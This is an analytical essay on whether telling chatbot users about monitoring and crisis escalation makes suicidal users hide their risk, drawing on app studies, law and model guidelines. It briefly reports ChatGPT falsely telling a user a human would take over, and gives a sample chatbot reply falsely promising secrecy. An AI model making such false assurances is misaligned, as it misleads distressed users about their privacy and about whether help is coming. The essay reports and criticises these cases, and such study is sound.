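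The notice doesn't seem to have driven many people out of the study. In the second group, 672 people agreed to take part and downloaded the app, and only 22 did not finish the first questionnaire. In the first group, 160 of 784 people left, but they could have done so for many reasons, including dull questions.

Clinicians did not reach most of the people who triggered alerts. Some may have been at work or unwilling to answer an unknown number, while others may have been avoiding the conversation, as the researchers point out. Clinicians reached a higher share of the second group, when they could also send text messages, and 28 of the 98 successful contacts were by text. But some people in that group triggered several alerts, which gave clinicians more chances to reach them.

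### What people told the clinicians

A clinician who reached someone asked four more questions, about recent suicidal thoughts and past suicide attempts. In the first group, 22 people answered them, and 15 said "no" to all four. All of them had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on the app, often shortly before. In the second group, 30 of 71 such assessments were negative.

Some of these people may have hidden from a human what they had just told an app, as people in the app study described by Psychiatric News seem to have done. But the questions also differed, so someone who had thought about hurting themselves without wanting to die could truthfully report it on the questionnaire and answer "no" to the clinician. Others may have tapped the wrong answer, or later decided that a passing thought did not count.

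Only one person in either group told a clinician that they were having current suicidal thoughts. This participant had ignored calls, emails and texts after a first alert. A month later, they triggered a second alert and again didn't answer the phone, but they replied to texts and described concrete plans. They declined to make a safety plan, and the clinician couldn't reach their emergency contact, so the clinician asked a county crisis service to check on them. When police working with the service visited, the participant denied any intention of suicide.

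The same participant gave very different answers to an app, a clinician sending texts and a police officer at the door. The danger may have passed by the time the police arrived, or the participant may have said what would make the police leave.

### Did people disclose less after the first alert?

By the end of the month, participants knew from experience what an honest answer could lead to. If this had put them off, they might have hidden their thoughts the second time they were asked. Of the 133 people in the second group who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm at the start, 83 completed the second questionnaire. Thirty-eight of them reported such thoughts again and 45 did not.

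So at least 38 people were willing to trigger a second alert. The other 45 may have felt better or hidden their thoughts to avoid another call, and regression to the mean would also produce a drop. The 50 who didn't complete the second questionnaire may include the people who most disliked the first call. Glasner and colleagues don't compare the later answers of people clinicians reached with those of people they didn't, so their results can't show whether contact changed disclosure. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because people who pick up the phone probably differ from those who don't.

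Most alerts came from the questionnaire. In the second group, only 50 of the 284 alerts came from chats. Many people may have been willing to answer a direct question but not to raise the subject themselves. However, the questionnaire also picked up milder or less specific thoughts, so the two methods did not detect exactly the same thing. If people mainly disclose suicidal thoughts when asked, a chatbot that waits for users to mention suicide will miss many who have such thoughts, even if nobody is deliberately hiding them.

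In a separate test, the software that checked the chats flagged all 58 conversations in which clinical experts had identified active suicidal ideation, and wrongly flagged only two of 309 others. But the experts had identified the ideation from the text, so the test didn't measure how well the software would do with users who keep such thoughts to themselves.

### Users who didn't believe the notice

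The researchers interviewed seven people from the second group who had triggered an alert. Several were glad that a clinician had contacted them. One said the contact made them respect the app more, because they knew someone was monitoring what they told the AI.

Several were also surprised, including some who remembered the notice. One had expected an automated message at most, and another thought the app would just give out a phone number. They suggested a clearer warning, such as a separate page at sign-up saying that someone might call.

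The surprise makes the 214 disclosures harder to interpret. Some people may have answered honestly because they did not believe anyone would call. If so, a more convincing notice or a reputation for actually calling could lead more people to hide their thoughts. The seven interviews can't settle this. Each interviewee received $50, and people who had been avoiding the clinicians were unlikely to agree to talk about it for an hour.

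Sona's users had also signed up for a study of a well-being app and could expect questions about their mental health. Someone using ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet doesn't expect such questions, and would probably be much more shocked by a phone call from OpenAI.

### The missing experiment

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that compares how much suicidal risk chatbot users disclose when some receive a notice about monitoring or escalation and others do not. The closest studies each lack at least one part of this design.

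*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) varied whether users saw a notice. Ten computer science students did everyday tasks, such as drafting emails, on a copy of ChatGPT. In the second of two sessions, a panel warned them whenever they tried to send a message containing details such as names or addresses, and offered to remove or replace those details.

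Without the panel, students focused on their tasks and showed little concern for privacy. With it, they protected more information, sometimes using their own methods. They always worked without the panel first, so practice may have contributed to the change. The panel also made it easy to act on its warning, and the information was made up for the study. The warning's timing may have helped too, since a message that appears just as someone is about to press "send" is harder to overlook than Sona's notice at the start.

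| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gratch and colleagues | Whether participants thought a person was watching | Fear of judgment and efforts to make a good impression |
| The experiment with 555 undergraduates | Whether researchers said they would follow up on high-risk answers | Suicidal ideation on a questionnaire |
| Hadi Nezhad and colleagues | Whether a privacy warning appeared before sending | Handling of personal details |
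| Glasner and colleagues | Nothing, since everyone saw the same notice | Suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire and in chats |

Of these studies, only the undergraduate experiment both varied a notice and measured suicidal ideation. But the students were filling in a survey, whereas a chatbot user may be in the middle of a long, personal conversation when a warning appears.

A company could fill this gap without deceiving anyone by using the kind of randomized test and confidential survey outlined earlier. Every user would have the same safeguards and access to the same information about them. A random half would see that information on a separate page at sign-up, as one of Sona's users suggested, and the other half would find it in the usual terms.

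Public reactions to company announcements could provide weaker evidence. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 2.5 million posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, which found that users became more aware of privacy after security incidents and after new features that raised privacy questions. OpenAI's August 2025 statement could have had a similar effect. But people who complain about monitoring on a forum may keep telling the chatbot the same things, as many of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed did despite their worries.

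OpenAI could check its records for a sudden drop in conversations about suicide after the statement, much as Penney did with Wikipedia views. Outsiders can't, because OpenAI published no estimate of such conversations until two months after the statement.

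## Should a safeguard be visible or discreet?

A company can be open about one part of a safeguard and discreet about another. It has to decide whether to disclose that it monitors chats, whether to disclose what triggers a response, whether to show users when a response begins, and whether to require them to agree to it beforehand.

In their phone study, for example, Bentley and colleagues told participants about the calls and the pop-up but not the cut-off. Participants could still find the cut-off by changing their rating and seeing whether the pop-up went away. Showing people that a safeguard has been set off can therefore reveal what triggers it.

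The table applies these four choices to ChatGPT, based on OpenAI's public descriptions. The last column is an estimate from the clinic, phone and crisis line studies, because nobody has measured how much people hide under each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Does OpenAI disclose it? | Does it disclose the trigger? | Does the user see it happen? | Did the user agree to it? | Likely incentive to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
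| Changed reply | Yes, in blog posts | In general terms | Only as a different kind of answer | Not separately | Low, unless the replies become generic |
| Hotline card | Yes | In general terms | Yes | No, but the user decides whether to call | Low |
| Chosen contact | Yes | In general terms | Yes, before a reviewer sees the case | Yes | Moderate, from shame or not wanting to worry the contact |
| Parental alert | Yes, but not prominently to teenagers | In general terms | Unclear | Only to linking the accounts | High, especially if the teenager fears the parent |
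| Human review | Yes, in published rules | In general terms | Not unless something follows | Not separately | Low to moderate, mainly from shame |
| Police referral for danger to others | Yes, in published rules | In general terms | Not beforehand | No | High, including among suicidal users who wrongly think it applies to them |

If these estimates are right, a user's incentive to hide signs of risk depends more on who learns of the danger, and whether the user chose that person, than on how visible the safeguard is.

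### The case for discretion

People may write more naturally if nothing reminds them that someone could act on their words, which would give the detector more accurate information. Some of the evidence supports this. Most of the Facebook users seemed to share less about themselves once researchers could read their posts, and some participants in the phone study lowered a high rating after a pop-up. But a monitoring notice made no noticeable difference to the 555 undergraduates. None of these people were talking to a chatbot, so the evidence applies only by analogy.

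Even if it is correct, the advantage may not last. A discreet safeguard has to lead to action to help anyone, and that action reveals it to the people it reaches. Suppose that in the earlier example of 200 at-risk users, a covert safeguard finds 160 of them in its first year. Users then learn about it and feel deceived, so 60% of those at risk hide it, compared with 40% under a safeguard that was visible from the start. From then on, the covert safeguard would find 76 people a year and the visible one 104. Each would have found 312 people after three years, and the covert safeguard would then fall behind. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many more people would hide their risk after such a discovery, but a comparison that covers only the first year will favor secrecy.

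Discretion can also make thresholds harder to game, which is a good reason not to publish a classifier's exact cut-off or a list of flagged phrases. It is a weaker reason to keep the general rule secret, because people who don't know the rule may assume that even mild thoughts will trigger an alert, and hide them. A company could describe the kinds of situation that lead to an alert without revealing how its software scores them, though no study has tested whether this makes users more open.

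The best-supported argument for discretion is that a warning can interrupt a helpful conversation. Varadarajan and colleagues found that 81% of survey respondents had received generic or repetitive replies when they used AI for emotional support, and 64% of those thought a chatbot should not respond that way. When participants ranked replies to a statement about suicide, they preferred one that acknowledged the person before showing crisis resources to one that showed the resources immediately.

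The same survey asked about delays in acting on suicidal or self-harm urges. Among the 98 people who answered, delaying was more common if the chatbot had more often helped them organize their thoughts. People who were already calmer may have found such conversations easier, so the chatbot may not have caused the delay. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful about breaking off a conversation to display a notice.

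This argument supports changing a chatbot's replies without announcing it each time. Nobody else learns what the user wrote, so the user has less to object to. The argument does little to justify secretly messaging a relative, since the company could keep the conversation going and still tell the user about the message.

### The case against discretion

People can't consent to something they don't know about. Tran and colleagues' survey of ChatGPT users suggests that good intentions may not make up for a lack of consent, though it covered data sharing in general, not alerts.

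A common reply is that people in a suicidal crisis can't make a considered decision. Ursula Whiteside, interviewed by Frances (2025) in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, described suicidal thinking as a kind of tunnel vision in which people may make permanent decisions they would never otherwise make. So a refusal during a crisis may not reflect what the person will want a week later. This is a reason to override some refusals, but also to ask people what they want before a crisis, which a covert system can't do.

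Secrecy can also damage trust when people find out. Some of the teenagers Fox and colleagues surveyed, and some of the hotline users Mad in America surveyed, had become more guarded after someone acted without involving them. People might feel less betrayed by a chatbot than by a therapist, since they may expect less loyalty from a software company. But they might feel more betrayed if they chose the chatbot because they thought nobody else was there.

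Discreet safeguards also make mistakes harder to correct, because a user who sees no warning can't explain, for example, that the alarming passage comes from a short story. Mistakes are common in at least one similar system. Officials in Lawrence, Kansas, decided that almost two-thirds of the incidents flagged by their school software were not real problems.

A mistake will harm some people more than others, since an unnecessary message that one family laughs off could bring armed police to someone else's door. On Georgia's crisis line, counselors who sent help were more likely to send law enforcement where there were no mobile crisis teams. Many trans people also feel unsafe calling hotlines. This evidence is about who gets or fears a police visit after a call, so it can't show whether chatbots make more mistakes about any particular group. Under OpenAI's stated policy, police visits are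 a risk mainly for users the company considers a danger to others. For suicidal users, the more likely harm is a mistaken alert to a relative who reacts badly.

### The case for visibility

Some people speak up because they want someone to step in. Participants in Whiteside's focus groups wanted chatbots to act, and one of Sona's users respected the app more after a clinician got in touch. Seven people in Knorr and Ammerman's study said that knowing help was available encouraged them to answer accurately. A discreet safeguard can't attract these people, because they don't know it exists.

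However, these groups were all small, and most members had joined a peer support group or a study in which someone might contact them. The broader evidence is less encouraging. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people with several signs of higher risk had almost no preference for crisis resources or a handoff over a continued conversation. In the phone study, 80% of people who had considered concealing suicidal thoughts did not want the call.

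People's reasons for choosing AI suggest which visible safeguards would put them off most. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked for the most important reason, 49% gave an interpersonal one, such as not wanting to burden or worry someone, and only 6% gave distrust or fear of the system. A promise not to involve the authorities may therefore reassure fewer people than companies expect, while the prospect of a message to a sister or friend could worry many. The survey did not ask about alerts, so this is an inference from why people avoid talking to others.

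A warning on the screen also appears when someone is in distress, and it shows them what kind of statement triggers a message.

### Publishing the rules without interrupting

One compromise is to explain the monitoring in advance but not display a warning during a crisis. Many users would then write as freely as before, and the company could truthfully say it had told them.

The recorded doctor's visits offer some support for this, because students who heard about the exceptions to confidentiality were no less willing to return than students who heard nothing about confidentiality. In Knorr and Ammerman's phone study, a few people asked for a fuller explanation of the safety rules.

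The main weakness is that people may not read the rules. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 chatbot users, 13 of whom never read privacy policies. People won't hide anything because of a rule they haven't read, but they won't be informed by it either. If a company chooses this design because it expects users to overlook the rules, the design is in practice close to covert monitoring, and users may feel just as deceived when they find out.

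A separate page at sign-up would be harder to miss. But several of Sona's users remembered its notice and were still surprised that a real person contacted them. An example might work better than a general statement. The page could describe someone who writes about a suicide plan, then explain who would read the message, who might hear about it and how soon.

### Choosing a contact in advance

If users choose the contact who will be alerted, they can decide while they are thinking clearly, avoid a relative they fear and warn the contact what to expect. Whiteside's focus groups asked for this, and it fits the finding that consent makes sharing more acceptable. But no published study shows that people with a chosen contact disclose more to a chatbot, or that such alerts prevent suicides.

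Low uptake could mean that the feature helps very few people. If 10% of the 200 at-risk users in the earlier example named a contact and the detector found 80% of them, only 16 people would receive help this way. For the feature to reach the 104 people that the visible safeguard found, 65% of the at-risk users would have to name a contact. OpenAI reports good adoption of Trusted Contact but gives no numbers, and NPR's reporter had trouble finding the feature.

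The people who sign up may also be the ones who need it least. Jennifer Lockman expects people who have never opened up to anyone to be more reluctant to sign up. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 40% of participants said they used AI partly because they had nobody they trusted to talk to. A company could let such users name a crisis service or a clinic instead of a friend, if those services had the staff to respond.

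More users would probably name a contact if the company asked everyone at sign-up, with an easy way to decline, than if users had to find the setting themselves. But someone who names a partner in January may be afraid of that partner by June, so the company would need to remind users to check their choice. Contacts also might not answer, as happened with the Sona user who described concrete suicide plans.

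### Asking before escalating

A chatbot, or the person reviewing the chat, can also ask for permission before contacting anyone. US crisis lines try to do this first, and callers agreed to at least one step to stay safe on 76% of the imminent-risk calls that Gould and colleagues studied. This is fairly good evidence that many people in serious danger will cooperate with a trained counselor. But these people had called a crisis line, which a chatbot user may have been hoping to avoid.

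For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 US adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis and interviewed 16 mental health experts. They conclude that a chatbot should make users more prepared to take a positive step, such as contacting another person, while reducing the danger of a harmful one. Asking for permission fits this approach because it gives a hesitant person time to talk through what would happen. But the survey relied on memories of past crises and did not test such a conversation.

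It is harder to decide what a chatbot should do when a user refuses to let the company contact someone. If the company does so anyway, users will learn that the question was only a formality. If it always respects the answer, it will sometimes do nothing for a person who is about to die. Someone who has lost consciousness can't answer. The company could say in advance that it will ask first except when someone appears to be in immediate danger, which is roughly how 988 works. Users would still fear that exception, and those closest to meeting it would have the most reason to hide their risk.

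### Starting mild and acting late

Companies can also begin with the mildest useful response and do more only if the danger continues. In her interview with Frances, Whiteside recommended that a chatbot first judge how urgent the situation is, then urge human contact more firmly as distress rises. In an acute crisis, it might offer to connect the person to 988 and help them through the next ten minutes. She and other experts also urged chatbot companies to avoid "carceral responses", which resemble punishment or detention. This is expert opinion, not the result of a trial, and Whiteside's views are informed by her clinical work and her own experience of suicidal thoughts.

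The mildest steps may not achieve much. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that few people use a crisis line when a website displays its number regardless of context. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89% of participants had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, and nearly all of them approved. Yet those who saw such suggestions more often were no more likely to have contacted a professional or a trusted person. Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with roughly double the odds of contacting someone trusted. The survey can't show cause and effect, but a company could easily test whether suggesting that people talk to a friend works better than displaying a number.

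AB 1988, a California bill that is now inactive, would have required chatbots to respond to crisis statements in two stages. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a chatbot would have had to respond to a first credible crisis statement with a warning that encouraged the user to seek human support and gave the number for the 988 crisis line. After a second such statement within 72 hours, it would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case.

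The pause would have guaranteed that a person looked at the case and stopped a chatbot from giving harmful replies in the meantime. It would also have cut off someone in distress, possibly in the middle of the night. Users would soon have learned that mentioning suicide twice ends the conversation. The later stages of a staged design therefore need to be tolerable, since people may change what they write to avoid triggering them.

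A company can set a high threshold for acting without a user's consent, such as by contacting the police, and promise to keep to it. Frankel and Kartik's model suggests that people would then be more honest, but the phone studies are inconclusive on this. A high threshold will also miss people who play down a serious plan.

A promise to keep reporting thresholds high may be difficult to keep. OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting violence after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and most people would probably agree that the old criteria had failed. A death that a company could have prevented gets far more attention than the people who kept talking because the threshold was high. Public pressure may lower thresholds over time, and users who know this may not believe the promise.

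### When a teenager fears a parent

An alert about a teenager will most likely go to a parent, who can remove dangerous objects, stay with the child and arrange treatment. But the parent may also be violent, or the cause of the child's distress. Teenagers often hide things even from loving parents. In the phone study where the team called a parent first, adolescents lowered their high ratings far more often than adults did.

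The National Youth Rights Association's *Idaho Law Prevents Minors from Accessing Suicide Hotline without Parent Consent* describes a state law that requires crisis counselors to get a parent's consent before counseling a minor, except in a medical emergency. Lee Flinn, the director of Idaho's 988 service, said that in most of these situations the minor hangs up. The association opposes the law and gives no figures. Requiring a parent's permission before any conversation is also a much bigger obstacle than a possible alert during a crisis. But Flinn's account suggests that some teenagers will give up help to keep a parent from knowing.

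Oregon's rules for clinicians are more flexible. Since 2022, medical and mental health providers have had to tell a parent, guardian or other protective person when a minor is at serious and imminent risk of suicide, according to the State of Oregon's *HB3139 Best Practices*. Providers should include the minor in the process and let them object. They don't have to tell someone they reasonably believe has abused the minor or may do so. The Oregon Legislature's text of the bill also makes exceptions if disclosure could endanger the minor or is not in the minor's best interest.

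A chatbot company could copy some of this. Reviewers could check the conversation for signs of abuse before alerting a parent, and teenagers could name another adult, such as an aunt or school counselor, to be alerted instead. But reviewers know far less about a family than a clinician does, and a teenager may never have mentioned the abuse. Letting teenagers replace a parent without giving a reason would protect some of them, but others would use the option to avoid a parent who could have helped.

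### What the law requires companies to disclose

As of late 2026, US chatbot laws mostly require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. They contain much less about who may read a chat or receive an alert.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations, which probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. A company must have a protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal ideation to a crisis service, and must publish details of the protocol on its website. It must also make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise.

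The law therefore makes the hotline referral visible, but it does not expressly require a company to tell users that staff may read their chats or that a relative or the police may hear about them. A company with these practices might have to include them in the published "details", a word the law does not define. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

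From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made and how they detect and respond to suicidal ideation. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports, but a drop in referrals will be as hard to interpret as a drop in flags. Companies must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, but the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, according to the Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots*.

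New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and refer users to a crisis service, but that section does not require publishing the protocol. A separate section, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani, in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

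New York's notice could mislead people about monitoring. Someone who sees "not communicating with a human" several times a day might reasonably conclude that no human will ever see what they write. But staff may read conversations the chatbot flags, even if software writes every reply.

Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026. Before they offer an AI companion, companies in both states must publicly disclose how they detect and respond to suicidal ideation, and they must report their referrals every year, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Mayer Brown (2026) describes a requirement to publish the protocol on the company's website and wherever people use the chatbot, including in the app, which gives users a better chance of seeing it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* compares the laws of the three western states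 and describes Washington's as the most prescriptive and California's as the most limited.

As of late August 2026, the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted chatbot laws in 15 states. It sorts their requirements into categories such as age checks, regular disclosures and harm detection, but has no category for telling users that a person may read their messages or alert someone. This suggests that legislators have not made such notice a priority.

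California went further for children with Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. Companies will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Those that allow children must publish a child safety policy. When a company concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it can either alert a parent whose account is linked or offer the child a direct route to 988 or a similar service.

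That choice would let a company avoid alerting a parent whom the child fears. But *A Victory for Children*, the California State Senate's press release about the final bill, describes "requiring notice to a parent" in such cases and also when the company knows that a child has self-harmed. It does not mention a choice. Eichen and Leong's description is more specific than the press release's brief summary, but companies will need to follow the wording of the law itself.

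An earlier version of the bill would have alerted parents sooner and more often. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyzes the June draft, which required a notification within 12 hours if a linked account showed a substantial risk of harm. The draft also required companies to tell children with linked accounts, in age-appropriate language, that a parent might receive an alert. Of all these measures, this requirement to tell children came closest to mandating a notice that could affect what users disclose. The press release on the final bill does not mention it.

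European law is stricter about data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies must tell people why they process their personal data, on what legal basis and who may receive it. A conclusion that someone is suicidal probably counts as health data, which a company can process only on special grounds, such as explicit consent. Another ground is protecting a person's life, but only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent. That may apply to someone unconscious, but it is a poor basis for scanning every user's messages. Fully covert monitoring would therefore be very hard to justify. But the GDPR doesn't require a warning at the moment of distress, and a clear privacy notice may be enough.

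Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It also requires companies that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. This rule probably doesn't cover a chatbot that detects despair in typed words, but it could cover one that detects despair in a user's tone of voice.

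### Testing a notice before relying on it

A company that wants to add a notice should first check whether people understand it. It could show drafts to a varied group, including people who have had suicidal thoughts, and ask what they think would happen if a user made particular statements. If many expect the police when the actual response is a text message to a friend, the company can fix the wording before users see it.

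The company can then run a randomized test like the one described earlier, giving everyone the same safeguards and varying only how prominent the notice is. This raises an ethical problem because some of the people in the experiment may be in danger. Turning off alerts for half the users, or falsely telling them that nobody was monitoring, might give a clearer answer, but it would mean withholding help from people at risk or lying to them.

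Even an honest test leaves one group less informed than the other. This is easier to defend while nobody knows whether a prominent notice does more good or harm, and if the less informed group is shown at least as much as it would have been without the test. Where the law requires a prominent notice, the company can only compare different wordings of it.

Asking for consent is awkward because fully explaining the test would itself give users a prominent notice. The company could instead tell all users that it sometimes tests how it explains its safeguards, and let them opt out. An independent ethics board should review the plan. In 2014 Facebook faced strong criticism after researchers revealed that it had altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users, without their specific agreement, to see whether this affected the emotions they expressed. A test involving suicidal users would deserve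 much closer scrutiny.

The confidential survey needed to detect hiding creates another problem. If someone reports a suicide plan in the survey, researchers may feel obliged to act, but a survey that leads to action gives people the same reason to hide as the chatbot does. A method called randomized response avoids this. Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If a share y of the group answers "yes", the estimated share with suicidal thoughts is

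2y − 1

So if 52.5% answer "yes", about 5% have had suicidal thoughts. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" reflects the coin toss or the person's own experience, so researchers have nobody to report. But at a true rate of 5%, the method needs about 21 times as many people as a direct question to give an equally precise estimate. Some people may also distrust the coin or misunderstand the instructions. And since researchers can't identify who needs help, they should give crisis resources to everyone who takes part.

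Before the test starts, the company should decide what result would end it. People outside the company could check the data at set times and stop the test if, for example, the notice group reported just as much risk in the survey but the detector found far fewer of its members. The company should also commit to publishing the results, because it might be tempted to hide evidence that its safeguard deters people.

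Researchers normally ask a parent's permission before including a minor in a study, but that could exclude the teenagers who most fear a parent's involvement. The study would then underestimate how much parental alerts deter teenagers. An ethics board can sometimes waive the requirement. A company might also test notices first with 18- and 19-year-olds, although most of them no longer have accounts linked to a parent.

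If a notice does make people hide signs of risk, the company could keep the notice but change the safeguard it describes, for instance by letting users choose who receives an alert, and then test again.

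## What should a chatbot say when a user asks whether it will tell anyone?

When a user asks a chatbot, "Will you report me?", the answer may affect how much more they say. If the chatbot promises secrecy, they may describe a suicide plan and then learn from a worried friend that the promise was false. If it recites a policy, they may close the app. If it answers vaguely, they may assume the worst, as many therapy clients did about hospitalization.

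### What the companies' guidelines require

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. The current version, from October 29, 2026, is built on five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Under a new part of the Spec on memory, a model must not claim that something is stored, deleted or forgotten unless it knows this (Cornelißen, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). A chatbot that tells a user "I'll forget you told me" would usually break this rule.

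In an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) committed to safeguarding people's privacy wherever its models are used, as one of its "red-line principles". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that these principles did not change in October 2026. But OpenAI's own staff read flagged chats, so safeguarding privacy does not mean keeping them secret. The company also promises to be open about the important rules behind its models' behavior, but only in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other companies that build on its models to do the same but does not require it.

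OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced extra principles for users aged 13 to 17, including that the model should take particular care with self-harm and with requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior. So ChatGPT should not simply agree when a teenager asks it to keep a suicide plan secret.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic published in January for its Claude models, rules out even white lies and discourages deliberate vagueness, though Claude may choose what to emphasize and put things kindly. It also tells Claude to always refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, as quoted in TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude's 'Constitution,' and hints at chatbot consciousness*. These rules prohibit Claude from falsely reassuring a user that a conversation is secret, but it can answer accurately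 only if it has correct information about whether anyone will be told.

### What the model can know

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can rely only on what appears in the current conversation and rarely has information about safeguards outside it. The Model Spec does not describe monitoring, which is a separate part of the product.

A chatbot can repeat the company's published rules if it learned them in training or if the company adds them to the conversation. It usually can't tell whether a classifier has flagged the chat or a reviewer is reading it. Its information about the rules may also be out of date. In a conversation with NPR's reporter, ChatGPT at first failed to recognize the Trusted Contact feature. Someone deciding whether to mention suicidal thoughts could have taken that to mean nobody else would hear about them.

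Chatbots can also promise help that isn't coming, and a person who believes them may wait for it. *AI Craziness*, a commentary on lawsuits over suicides, describes a case in which ChatGPT repeatedly told a user that a human would take over the conversation. The user learned that this was untrue only after asking.

The problem is harder when another company's app runs on the same model. That company may or may not have its own reviewers, and the model may not have that information. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and other organizations, says chatbots detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways. It wants the industry to agree on guidance, starting with suicide and self-harm.

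A company could give its model a short, current statement of who may read a chat, who may receive an alert and what the model can't see. It could then ask the model about privacy in a few hundred ways and count the answers that contradict the statement. This would measure accuracy, but not whether accurate answers make people more open.

### What the evaluations test

Some recent evaluations come close to testing how a chatbot responds to someone who is hiding how bad things are. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) describes one called SIM-VAIL. In SIM-VAIL, one AI model plays a user with a psychological vulnerability, such as depression or mania, and an aim, such as playing down symptoms or risks. It talks to a chatbot for up to ten exchanges, and another model scores the chatbot's replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly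 harmful).

The researchers ran every combination of five vulnerabilities and six aims three times on each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations in all. On average, the chatbots gave moderately concerning replies to users who played down their symptoms. The replies were worse when those users had depression, mania or psychosis. Replies also became more concerning as conversations went on, so a test of a single reply would have missed some of the problem.

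The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often real users get bad replies. The nine chatbots were also older models, the newest from 2025, and newer versions generally did better than their predecessors. A low score doesn't mean that the chatbot detected hidden suicidal thoughts, because it can give a harmless reply without detecting them.

Clinicians often disagreed about the replies too. The correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same reply was only 0.41, slightly lower than the correlation between a clinician and the scoring model (0.49). Automated scoring may therefore be about as reliable as one clinician's opinion, which is not very reliable.

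OpenAI developed its own test, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Because most earlier tests had focused on emergencies, this one also covers everyday difficulties, which makes it more relevant to people who never state their risk outright. OpenAI's safety report on *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also includes mental health tests with simulated adversarial users.

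A chatbot could score well on supportiveness and still mislead users about who reads their chats. A useful test would have a distressed user ask about privacy partway through a conversation, because a model that answers correctly when the question is asked on its own may wrongly reassure someone who sounds frightened.

### How therapists explain the limits

Therapists face the same question and usually try to answer it before the client asks. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to discuss the limits of confidentiality at the start of treatment, unless that isn't feasible or would be harmful, and again when circumstances change. Therapists typically explain that sessions are private, with exceptions such as child abuse or serious danger to the client or someone else.

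That may not be specific enough for someone with suicidal thoughts. "Serious danger" could mean a plan for tonight or a thought that has come and gone for years. Many of the clients in Blanchard's dissertation wanted to be told how likely they were to end up in the hospital if they spoke. He concluded that therapists should explain clearly and fully what leads to hospitalization and what else might happen, so clients can make an informed decision.

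This conclusion is reasonable, but Blanchard asked people what would have helped them and did not test whether it did. Explaining the limits of confidentiality would have shown some people that their fears were exaggerated, but it would have confirmed the fears of others. Adolescents in the study by Lothen-Kline and colleagues disclosed less after a warning that researchers might tell their parents. The argument for explaining the limits therefore rests partly on honesty, whatever the effect on disclosure.

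Clinicians can also ask what makes it feel unsafe to talk. Ursula Whiteside told Frances that many people are afraid to admit suicidal thoughts because they might be judged, be treated differently or lose control of their choices. Someone who fears the police needs to know the rules, while someone who fears judgment may mainly need a calm response.

Clinicians generally recommend asking directly about suicide too. Research doesn't support the common worry that the question could put the idea in someone's head. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 studies, none of which found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked. A 2018 meta-analysis by Blades and colleagues found small reductions. But the participants were answering researchers, usually in studies with safety procedures,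 and this research predates today's chatbots. It supports asking the question, but not asking it every day or responding badly to the answer.

### A poor answer and a better one

Suppose a 24-year-old American has spent half an hour telling ChatGPT that she lost her job and can't sleep. Then she types, "If I tell you something, will you report me?"

A poor answer would be "You're safe here, and everything you share stays between us. If you are in crisis, please call 988." The first sentence is false, because staff may read the chat. The second doesn't respond to anything the user wrote, and may come across as an attempt to pass them on to someone else.

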